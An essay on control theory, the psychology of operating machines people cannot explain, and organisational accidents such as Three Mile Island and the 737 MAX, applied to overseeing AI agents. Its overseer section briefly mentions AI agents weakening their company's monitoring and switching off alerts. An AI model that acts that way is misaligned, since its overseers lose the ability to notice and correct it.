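With d = 2 and k = 4, the room stays half a degree too cold. If someone opens a window and d doubles, the error doubles to one degree, and the heater responds without any information about the window. A car's cruise control can remove this kind of remaining error by also adding up past errors. On a steady hill, the running total settles at the extra throttle the hill requires. That total is a one-number record of the slope, which the controller has no sensor for.

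The formula suggests making k as large as possible, but delay makes this dangerous. Imagine a shower that is 10 degrees too hot, and someone who corrects the tap every minute. If the water responded at once, correcting the whole error would fix it in one step. Suppose instead that each correction is based on the temperature a minute earlier:

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k eₙ₋₁.

With k = 1, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, then repeat indefinitely. With k above 1, the swings grow. If the person corrects only a quarter of the error each time, the errors run 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, and shrink toward zero. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat allows for such lags by switching the heater off slightly before the room reaches the set temperature.

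To control a system by feedback, somebody, usually the designer, must have at least a rough model of how the system responds to correction, but nobody needs a model of the disturbance. Someone adjusting a shower that is too hot must know which way to turn the tap and roughly how long the water takes to respond. If they turn it the wrong way, each correction makes the problem worse. They don't need to know anything about boilers, or why the water was too hot.

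### When feedback is not enough

Some systems run away faster than anyone can correct them. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture from 1989, the control engineer Gunter Stein used the example of balancing a stick on the hand (Stein (2003) is the printed version). Once the stick begins to fall, its tilt grows at a rate of

p = √(g/L),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, if all its weight is at the top. The tilt of a one-metre stick doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and that of a 15-centimetre stick about every 0.09 seconds.

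Stein explained the difficulty with a result that goes back to Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. For disturbances of each frequency ω, let S be their effect with the controller working divided by their effect without it. The controller helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. For a system with a single runaway rate p, every controller that keeps it stable satisfies

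∫ ln S dω = πp,

with the integral running over all frequencies. For a system that is stable by itself, the total is zero. Either way, a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others, and the balance is worse for an unstable system. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but can't get rid of it.

A person balancing a stick can respond usefully only up to some frequency Ω, which Stein put at about 10 to 15 radians per second, or roughly two swings a second. All the amplification has to fit below that limit, so at some frequency S must be at least

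e^(πp/Ω).

If Ω is 12, that is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 centimetres and 8.3 for 15 centimetres. Knowing the stick's equation perfectly does not change this limit.

The designers of the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, ran into this limit. In some conditions the aircraft was about as unstable as a one-foot stick, far too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided. Its control computers and flexible frame allowed reliable corrections only up to about 40 radians per second. Several teams used advanced software to look for a controller that met the usual safety margins, and Stein reports that they agreed only late in the project that none could exist. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the requirement. The teams had a good model of the aircraft and could have used it to learn much earlier that no such controller was possible, but the model could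 not make the aircraft easier to control.

Corrections also have limited strength. If a deviation x grows at the rate px and the strongest available correction is U, no available correction can bring the system back once x exceeds U/p. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein cites press reports that the hardware worked but the control program became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough.

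Feedback doesn't help if the first error does irreversible damage. A thermostat can correct the temperature after a room gets a little cold, but no later correction will restore a file that an AI agent has deleted without a backup. In such cases the controller has to act on a prediction, as a mouse does when it runs for its hole before the cat strikes. Somebody must then know in advance which signs point to danger.

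### What this means for an overseer

Ashby noticed that a good regulator can give control to someone who knows much less than the regulator does. If a person chooses the target and a perfect regulator holds the outcome there, that person has complete control without dealing with any of the disturbances. A passenger who gives a skilled taxi driver an address doesn't need to know about the traffic. But this works only as long as the regulator is competent and pursues the target it was given, which AI agents don't always do. OpenAI's agents, for example, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

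An overseer who cannot rely on the regulator needs some model of the system, though possibly a coarse one. A hospital that can only keep or withdraw its tumour detector needs to know only whether the detector is good enough. A coarse model becomes dangerous when it merges conditions that call for different actions. For example, a monitoring screen with no alerts may mean that an agent is behaving well or that it has switched the alerts off. An overseer who can't tell these apart will sometimes do nothing when they should stop the agent. A model that was good enough for one job may also fail at the next, as it would have for the regulator that lost the distinction between 0 and 3.

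The machine's own model does not fill this gap. The running total in a cruise control represents the slope of a hill, but a driver who saw the number on the dashboard would not know that without learning how the controller works. The results of Wentworth and of Richens and Everitt give some reason to expect that very capable agents contain models of their surroundings, but neither result implies that people could read those models. Even a readable model would mainly describe the agent's surroundings, while the overseer needs a model of the agent. Psychologists have tested how much knowing how a machine works helps people operate it.

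## Can people control machines they cannot explain?

In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) put volunteers in charge of an imaginary sugar factory. They wanted to know whether people who learn to control a system also learn to answer questions about it.

On each turn the player chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and a computer works out how much sugar the factory makes. With the workforce W in hundreds and the output P in thousands of tons, the formula is

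P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1) + noise,

where the noise is −1, 0 or +1 at random. Output cannot go below 1 or above 12. The target is 9, and anything from 8 to 10 counts as a hit. Players see each output but never the formula.

The minus sign makes the factory awkward to run. Leave out the noise, and let the output start at 6. Nine hundred workers look like the natural choice for 9,000 tons, but they give 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, then 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, then 12 again, and so on for ever. If e is the distance from the target, a fixed workforce of 9 gives

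e(t) = −e(t−1),

so the error changes sign on every turn and never shrinks. Eight hundred workers do better, because 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, which is within the target band. But a player who keeps the same 800 drops straight back to 6, and needs 1,000 to stay at 10. The right workforce is always halfway between the present output and the target:

W = (P + 9)/2,

rounded up or down if necessary. Even with the noise, someone who followed this rule would hit the target on about five turns in six.

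Practice made Berry and Broadbent's volunteers better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked aloud as they worked. Talking aloud without instruction made no difference. People who controlled the factory better tended to give fewer correct answers. Broadbent and others came to believe that people learn in two ways, one deliberate and easy to report, the other unselective and hard to put into words, and that the two might interfere with each other.

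### Why good controllers gave worse answers

Eleven years later Berry helped to test a simpler explanation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces make 144 combinations. A typical question described one combination, such as a factory making 6,000 tons and a player hiring 900 workers, and asked what would happen next. Good controllers stay near the target, so they see only a small share of the combinations, and far fewer than bad controllers see.

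In their first experiment, 38 students ran the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had encountered fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). Students who had encountered more combinations gave more correct answers (a correlation of 0.37). They were right on 56 per cent of the questions about combinations they had encountered, and on 39 per cent of the others.

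The correlation between good control and good answers was very weak, at −0.10, and could easily be chance. In the original study, ten such correlations had averaged −0.31. Buchner and colleagues got a much stronger correlation, −0.73, when they used a statistical method to separate out ten students who had mostly done well at both tasks or badly at both. But removing such students tends to produce a negative correlation whatever the cause, so the −0.73 figure deserves little weight.

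A second experiment, with 81 students, partly contradicted their prediction. About half had to aim for a new target in each block. They saw more combinations than the others (39.5 on average, against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, against 9.7). Seeing more of a system apparently helps only if people see each part often enough to remember it.

This evidence therefore barely supports the claim that learning to control a system interferes with learning to explain it. The more modest finding, that practice improved control without improving answers, still holds. Buchner and colleagues said their results had no bearing on other evidence for a separation between controlling a system and explaining it. Their account may also explain part of the modest finding, since people who practise near the target learn mostly about what happens there.

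The 38 students hit the target on an average of 7.6 out of 30 turns in the first block and about 9 in the second. Someone using the halfway rule would have hit it on about 25. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers every turn, regardless of output, and these players averaged 10.3 hits. The students did get better at running a factory they could not explain, but on average they still did slightly worse than the simulated players who ignored its output.

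### What practice teaches

In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey argue that people who do not learn the formula instead learn a look-up table of particular situations and the responses that worked in them. They trained 20 volunteers on the sugar factory for two blocks of 40 turns, and the average number of hits rose from 8.2 to 13.0. Then they showed each volunteer all 12 levels of output, one at a time and without feedback, and asked what workforce would bring the factory to its target.

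The volunteers chose correctly 26 per cent of the time for levels they had met in training and 7 per cent of the time for levels they had not. A random choice would be right about one time in eight. They did not need to recognise a level as familiar to respond to it correctly. Knowledge of this kind is useful as long as the same situations recur, but it would be of little use to an overseer of AI agents who faces a problem unlike any earlier one.

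People can get better at a task before they can explain how to do it. Dienes and Fahey describe a 1989 experiment in which Stanley and colleagues stopped learners after every ten turns and asked them for complete instructions for the task. Other volunteers then tried to follow transcripts of the instructions, which helped only if the learners had given them at least four blocks after their own performance improved.

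Other experiments have found a closer connection between knowledge and control. In *You need to know*, Goode and Beckmann (2010) gave 75 people complete, partial or no information about the structure of a system and then set them goals to reach. Those with complete information controlled it best, and those with none did no better than chance. Berry and Broadbent's result for instruction was different, but so were their system and instructions, so the two findings need not conflict. They do show that the sugar factory alone is not enough to generalise from.

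Practice at control can also produce understanding if the system is small enough. Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, built a chatbot that communicated in emoji. It had four states and accepted two inputs, so people had only eight combinations to learn, although some had more than one possible result. People then had to predict its next response, steer it to a chosen response, or explain a response by saying which of two earlier inputs had made the difference. When they could see every step, explaining was hardest, and performance at steering fell least when the chatbot became more complicated. When some steps were hidden, people did about equally well at all three tasks.

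In their last experiment, Tikhonov and DeDeo trained each person in one of the tasks and tested them on the other two. People trained in control could also predict and explain, but those trained in prediction or explanation did not gain the other skills. This fits Woodward's account of understanding, because controlling a system means finding out what happens when you intervene. A player of the sugar factory also intervenes on every turn, but 60 turns are too few to try all 144 combinations.

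### How to fire a phaser

A player who knew the sugar factory's formula could have worked out the right response to any output. Most machines have parts rather than a single formula, so the equivalent is a device model, which is knowledge of how the machine works inside. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) measured how much such a model helps an operator.

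In one experiment, forty people learned ten procedures for operating a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Two procedures were for normal operation and eight were for faults. The aim was to make one of the lights flash, or to report that this was impossible. Half learned the procedures by rote. The others first studied a diagram and a few pages of text that described the panel as the control for the phasers of the starship *Enterprise* in the television series *Star Trek*. In this description, power flowed from the ship to a booster and on to two accumulators. The knob selected an accumulator, and the button for that accumulator released its energy to the phasers. Both groups then had the same training in the procedures.

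The people with the device model learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Everyone took two tests that day, and nearly everyone took a third a week later. Over the three tests, the model group used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time and the rote group 67 per cent. The model group was also faster, and Kieras and Bovair put the typical improvement at about 20 per cent. But it had spent 19 minutes learning the model, which saved only about 13 minutes of training, so learning the ten procedures by rote took less time overall.

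The model was more useful when people could improve on what they had learned. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps in some of the procedures. If the booster failed, for example, the official procedure was to switch on the power, select an accumulator, press its button, see that nothing happened, and then report the fault and shut down. But the booster had its own light, so someone who knew that all the power had to pass through the booster could tell as soon as the power was on that nothing would work, and go straight to the report. A week after training, the model group took such shortcuts on 48 per cent of the occasions that allowed one, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

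The model did not help with everything. When the phasers themselves had failed, the lights gave enough information to work out that trying the second accumulator was pointless, but most people tried it anyway. After a week, only 11 per cent of the model group handled this fault correctly, compared with 21 per cent of the rote group. People with the model were also more likely to conclude, without pressing the button to check, that the phasers could not fire. They seem to have trusted their reasoning when a quick test would have shown them they were wrong.

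### Relevance and depth

Kieras and Bovair thought that a device model helps only if people can use it to work out what to do. To test this, they asked ten more people to discover the procedures for themselves. The five who had studied the model found a first procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, close to the minimum of seven. The other five took about 24, although most of them found a procedure that needed only five. They worked through the controls from left to right or tried every combination. Some suspected a trick, and one complained, "You guys are changing the rules." The model helped when people first met a problem, but by the last round of faults the two groups were equally efficient, at just over eight actions per fault.

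How well people control a machine depends on which facts their mental model contains. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, divided 30 people among four sets of instructions for an imaginary weapon. One set explained the weapon's *Star Trek* physics at some length but left out how the controls were connected. People who read it needed 17.7 actions on average to deal with each situation. Those who read no explanation needed 24.3, a difference that could have been due to chance. The other two sets described which control affected which power path, one with the *Star Trek* story and one without. Both of those groups needed 6.3 actions.

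So a shallow fact about connections was more useful than a deep principle, because people could act on it. They could use it to predict that moving a particular knob would make power flow from the other accumulator. A theory of energy storage also lets people predict what would happen if something changed, but those predictions help an engineer design a better accumulator. Kieras and Bovair used the telephone as an example of a device that people can operate without a device model. Hardly anyone knows how the exchange works, but almost everybody can make a call because the procedures are few and obvious.

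They expected a device model to be valuable when operators could not rely on ordinary procedures, because the machine was new to them or had broken down, because they had forgotten the steps, or because someone wanted it to do something unusual. Their panel was a favorable test of this idea because a complete and accurate model of it fitted into one diagram. That is not true of an airliner's computers, and still less of a neural network.

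### Pilots and the flight computer

Airline pilots have far more practice than any volunteer in a laboratory, and they study how their aircraft work. On a modern airliner they spend much of a flight supervising a flight management system, a set of computers that can follow a programmed route from shortly after take-off almost to the runway. The system has different modes for different tasks, such as holding a chosen rate of climb or following a radio beam down to the runway. It sometimes changes modes without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set height or is about to fly too slowly.

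*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports a study of 20 airline pilots who each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience with computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The researchers gave them routine tasks, added some unusual events, and asked questions during the flight.

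Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse with unusual events. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle pushes the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot only pulls the levers back, they move forward again. The pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle first. Sixteen of the 20 left this out. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of them realised their mistake at once. They had the knowledge but had not used it when they needed it, which Sarter and Woods call "inert knowledge". Of the four who answered correctly, one could not say why the step was necessary.

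The sugar factory is a reason for some caution here, because describing a procedure is not the same as carrying it out. A pilot who felt the levers move might well grab them, and two of the 20 said they would hold them back by hand. Another event tested what pilots noticed rather than what they could describe. As each aircraft descended through about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that keeps an aircraft on the correct path down to the runway. Its pointer vanished from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. It is hard to notice that something has disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking at that display.

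The pilots also had trouble getting out of a mode. After the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams for landing, the researchers asked the pilots how to disengage the approach mode, which a pilot might need to do immediately to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots knew all three ways to do it. Seven knew none, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not.

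This kind of confusion can kill people. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally switched on go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew tried to land anyway and pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb. The nose eventually rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

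Experience helped the pilots in the simulator with only some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after typing in its targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. That is a common mistake, and pilots soon notice it on an ordinary flight. But the groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks, and abandoning a take-off was not one of them. Pilots rarely abandon a take-off, so a thousand hours of normal flying may never expose a gap in what they know. They learn a set of methods that work, and the displays often do not give them enough feedback to correct a false belief about the rest.

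### What's it doing now?

Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where an automated system does something its operators did not expect. *What's it doing now?*, a presentation by Boeing safety specialist Mumaw (2000), attributes such surprises to pilots losing track of what the automation is set to do. Mumaw believes pilots pick up "a limited repertoire of automation procedures" and have no underlying model for reasoning about the system's behaviour.

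Mumaw also described a new study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that would record where pilots looked. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 each made an hour-long simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Air traffic control changed their instructions several times so that they had to leave a mode and return to it. Three times, the researchers made the display show a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice. They also took away the glideslope again, and after the flight they tested each pilot's knowledge of the automation.

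The results, published in 2007, showed that the pilots looked at basic information such as speed and height much more than at the indicators that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was really on, and they missed changes the system made on its own. Sometimes they looked at the right indicator but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the study on this last point and adds that an operator can be aware of something without having looked at it. Eye-tracking records therefore need to be supported by evidence from what pilots say and do.

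A brighter light or a louder alarm would not fully solve the problem, because what people look for depends on what they expect. A pilot who knows that too steep a climb will make the system change modes has a reason to check the mode during a steep climb. When Sarter and Woods asked about this change, all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got it wrong. Those who got it wrong would have had no particular reason to check the mode. A device model therefore helps the person in charge know where and when to pay attention, a use that the phaser experiments hardly examined.

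Mumaw wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" model of the automation. Their training covered how to operate it, and he thought training should also explain why each mode exists and when to use it. This fits what Kieras found about useful facts, though a model may be hard to keep both simple and complete when a system has many interacting modes. Neither simulator study compared pilots who had learned different models, so it is unknown how many of the errors better teaching would have prevented.

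### Back to the real cockpit

Woods argues in the 1993 report that simple laboratory tasks can leave out parts of the work or make them look less important than they are. The sugar factory is in some ways easier than most real jobs, because it shows the result of every decision at once and mistakes do no harm, but it is harder in that players have about an hour to learn what a plant operator learns over years. For this reason Sarter and Woods studied working pilots with their usual instruments. But they fitted several events that a pilot may not meet in years into one hour, so their figures cannot show how often such errors happen on real flights.

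Each pilot also had to manage the automation alone. An instructor sat in the other seat and set new altitudes on request, but left the rest to the pilot. On a real flight, two pilots use checklists and share the work with air traffic controllers, so one person may catch what another has missed. That is less likely if both pilots had the same training and have the same gap in their knowledge.

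## Can an organisation understand what none of its members does?

Most organisations rely on people who know different things and can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, which two pilots with the same gap cannot do. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no engineer has ever understood all of them, yet Boeing designed the aircraft and airlines have flown it for more than fifty years.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people can have good reasons for a belief without having any evidence for it themselves, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. Hardwig believed in relativity, for example, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the mathematics. A layperson can check an expert only by asking other experts. Hardwig thinks it is usually irrational for laypeople to insist on thinking for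 themselves, because they would be replacing an informed judgement with a crude one. He makes an exception for people with grounds to suspect that the expert is biased or lying.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched the photographs for signs of short-lived "charmed" particles and found 47. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the report. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither they nor the experimenters could have built the equipment.

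Hardwig represents such cases as a chain of people, and an aircraft wing fits the pattern well:

- A metallurgist knows how strong an alloy is.
- An aerodynamicist knows that the load on the wing will not exceed 100 tonnes.
- A structural engineer takes the alloy's strength on the metallurgist's word and calculates that the wing can carry 160 tonnes.
- A chief engineer takes both loads on trust and concludes that the wing meets the required safety factor of 1.5, since 160 is more than 150.
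- A pilot takes the chief engineer's word for it.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence that the wing is safe. Hardwig leaves open whether the chief engineer and the pilot know this "vicariously", without having the evidence, or whether no individual knows it and only the group can say "we know".

### From shared knowledge to shared understanding

Suppose a supplier delivers a batch of alloy that is 10 per cent weaker. The wing can now carry only 144 tonnes, which is too little. The chief engineer, who knows only the figure of 160 tonnes, cannot work this out. The company can find out only if someone tells the structural engineer about the batch, and the structural engineer redoes the calculation and reports the result. A chain of trust can therefore be enough to know that a wing is safe but not enough to answer what-if questions about it.

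Boyd (2021) argues in *Group Understanding* that a group can understand something that none of its members does. He imagines two car-repair shops with equally skilled specialists. In one, the specialists trust each other and pass each car along in a fixed order. In the other, they work separately, distrust each other and keep rechecking each other's work. A car comes in with an odd noise caused by a combination of brake and wheel-alignment problems. Both shops can get rid of the noise, but only the first can explain it. Boyd concludes that a group grasps something when its members rely on one another to work it out and recognise that none of them could do so alone. He compares them to friends who together hold a rope that none could hold alone.

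Reliance cannot be enough, though. Each mechanic in the friendly shop might assume that a colleague had checked how the brakes and the alignment affect each other. The shop can explain the noise because its specialists talk about the place where their jobs meet. With 100 specialists there are

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

pairs of jobs that might affect each other. A company can appoint an expert for every part and still have nobody in charge of most of the pairs.

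An organisation also has to combine its members' knowledge in time to use it. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, discuss a case devised by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another knows which T-shirt he was wearing, and a third has seen a child in a similar T-shirt walking with a man in a park. Anyone who interviewed all three could work out where the boy probably was. Hiller and Randall think the police department still does not know this, because it has no system for combining the reports. If a computer matched the reports and printed an alert, they think the department would know, even before anyone read the print-out. They may be right, but someone would still have to read the print-out before it could help find the boy.

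A group may not know something even when all its members do. The philosopher Alexander Bird gives the story of the emperor's new clothes as an example, according to a review of *Knowing Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

An organisation therefore understands a system, in the sense that matters for control, if each part has somebody who knows it, somebody knows how the parts affect one another, and this knowledge can reach whoever has to act. Two well-documented accidents show how an organisation can have much of this knowledge and still fail.

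### The valve at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water under such high pressure that it did not boil. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top let steam out if the pressure rose too far. On 28 March 1979 the valve opened as it should but then failed to close. According to the *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, and the reactor went on losing cooling water for more than two hours.

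Other instruments could have corrected this mistake. A hot outlet pipe is a sign that the valve is leaking, but the pipe had been hot for weeks. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour behind.

The water level was misleading too. As the pressure fell, water boiled elsewhere in the cooling system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. Its level rose while the system as a whole was emptying. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill up, so when emergency pumps started automatically, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then above the water for long periods, and inspections years later showed that about half the core had melted. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

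Several people elsewhere already understood the danger. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level had risen there too, and the operators had interfered with the pumps. They did no serious harm, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another power company also saw the problem. None of their warnings reached the companies that ran the reactors.

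Those companies were not well prepared to receive warnings. The Kemeny Commission found that at Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, which could then wait months before anyone in the training department read them. The plant had installed the light in response to the same valve sticking open a year earlier, but during the accident the light helped to hide the problem.

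Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported that the commission blamed people more than equipment. But many of those people were nowhere near the control room that morning. The nuclear industry as a whole could have answered the operators' question of why the water level would rise while the pressure fell.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could tilt the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

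On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains why the aircraft baffled its crew. If another automatic system wrongly pushes the nose down, a pilot who pulls back on the control column trips a switch that stops it. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it disable the switch. Pulling back therefore stopped the other system but not MCAS, and the pilots could not tell which one was pushing the nose down. The designers could predict exactly what the aircraft would do, but it seemed unpredictable to a crew who had never heard of MCAS.

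The captain kept bringing the nose back up with a thumb switch. After MCAS had activated 21 times, he handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been using the switch. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening. They switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, although they knew nothing about MCAS either. They did not record in the aircraft's log that they had switched off the motor.

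During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA staff knew about the change, but the FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not, and it agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived this group. An international panel of regulators had concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS reached the certifiers in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to judge the function as a whole.

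Telling the pilots about MCAS was not enough. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board, had supposedly learned about the system and how to disable it. They switched off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. Manuals for early 737s described a way to relieve the load on the hand wheel, but later manuals left it out. That technique might not have saved flight 302, because it requires height that the crew probably did not have.

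### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied Three Mile Island for the Kemeny Commission, doubted that better communication could prevent every accident of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he worried most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly see. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next with little time or slack in between. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a few days to fix a timetable error, while operators at a nuclear plant may have only minutes to respond to a fault.

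Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on an organisation. Complexity causes unexpected interactions, so people on the spot must be free to investigate and improvise, whereas tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately. He thought no organisation could do both well. Extra safety devices might not help, because they add new interactions. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted when a metal plate, which its builders had added late as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant.

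By "inevitable" he did not mean frequent. If the chance of an accident in one year of running one reactor is p, the chance of at least one accident in n such years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/400 and n = 400, the probability of at least one accident is 63 per cent. American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979, and the Kemeny Commission concluded from an earlier government study that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in that time.

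Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow predicted. On American aircraft carriers, they watched crews launch and land jets about a minute apart on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Many of the sailors were about 20 years old, and most would move on within a few years. The crews coped by training constantly and watching each other's work. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations if they saw something wrong. In air traffic control centres, controllers with time to spare gathered behind a colleague with heavy traffic to look for conflicts the colleague might miss. The Berkeley group concluded that an organisation can follow central rules in quiet periods and shift authority to the people on the spot when work speeds up, which is close to what Perrow had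 thought impossible.

These crews check each other's work as persistently as the mechanics in Boyd's bad repair shop, but unlike the mechanics, they tell each other what they find. If they had trusted each other without checking, the carriers would have been more like Three Mile Island, where the operators trusted a misleading indicator light.

But carriers are a favourable case. Their crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and usually see a mistake at once, and a pilot who misses a landing can often fly round and try again. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good safety records, so its studies could not show how many organisations with the same habits had failed.

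In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces and found a string of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out to stop them before they took off.

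Sagan's evidence supports Perrow, but Three Mile Island supports him less than he thought. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 2001 that the accident could have been foreseen. The stuck valve, the rising water level and the operators' mistake with the pumps had already occurred together at Davis-Besse, and engineers had worked out why. The people who designed MCAS also understood it. Organisations can get better at passing on such knowledge. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to share reports of incidents, and no American power reactor has melted since. But sharing reports cannot help with an interaction that nobody has noticed yet, so Perrow may still be right about some accidents.

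### When no one has the missing piece

In both accidents, somebody understood the part of the system that the operators or pilots did not. Computer simulations are different if, as Humphreys held, they are opaque to groups as well as individuals. In Hardwig's account, every chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence, but most of the links in a long computation are operations that nobody has examined.

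Dividing those operations among enough people would not solve the problem. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", in which it would be hard to find anything that corresponded to turbulence or temperature. Even if a million people each understood one stretch of the tape, they might not know between them whether the water was warm.

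Schliesser (2026) sees more continuity with the past, since people have always depended on processes they could not follow (*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*). In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, he cites Adam Smith's 1776 remark that the number of people whose work supplies even a day-labourer "exceeds all computation". Governments have the same difficulty. A ruler who cannot watch a whole nation appoints officials, then needs inspectors to watch the officials.

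Schliesser expects something similar with AI. Machines that check other machines will be opaque too, and somebody will have to maintain and repair them, so people who can judge an answer will become more valuable. Proof-checking programs can now confirm many AI-written results in mathematics, which weakens his argument there. But he also draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that a correct proof does not replace what mathematicians used to learn while searching for one, such as which methods work and how fields are related.

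The comparison with the division of labour helps up to a point. A shepherd, a weaver and a tax official each understand their own work, so a patient investigator could reconstruct much of the process by interviewing them, but nobody can reconstruct what a neural network does by interviewing the people who trained it.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this leaves scientists with nobody to trust. On the view of trust Koskinen adopts, a climber who relies on a rope may be disappointed, but only a person can betray trust. Scientists can reasonably use an instrument they do not understand if they trust the people who built it and do understand it. If an AI system is essentially opaque, no such people exist, so scientists who use it rely on it blindly.

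One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image-recognition programs label almost any scene as a toaster. Scientists will probably notice if a program mistakes a seagull for a toaster, but they may miss a less absurd error.

Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a program could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. People answer for what they say even though they cannot observe how their own memories work. But scientists do not accept a claim just because a colleague remembers it. They expect reasons that others can examine, and an opaque program may not provide any.

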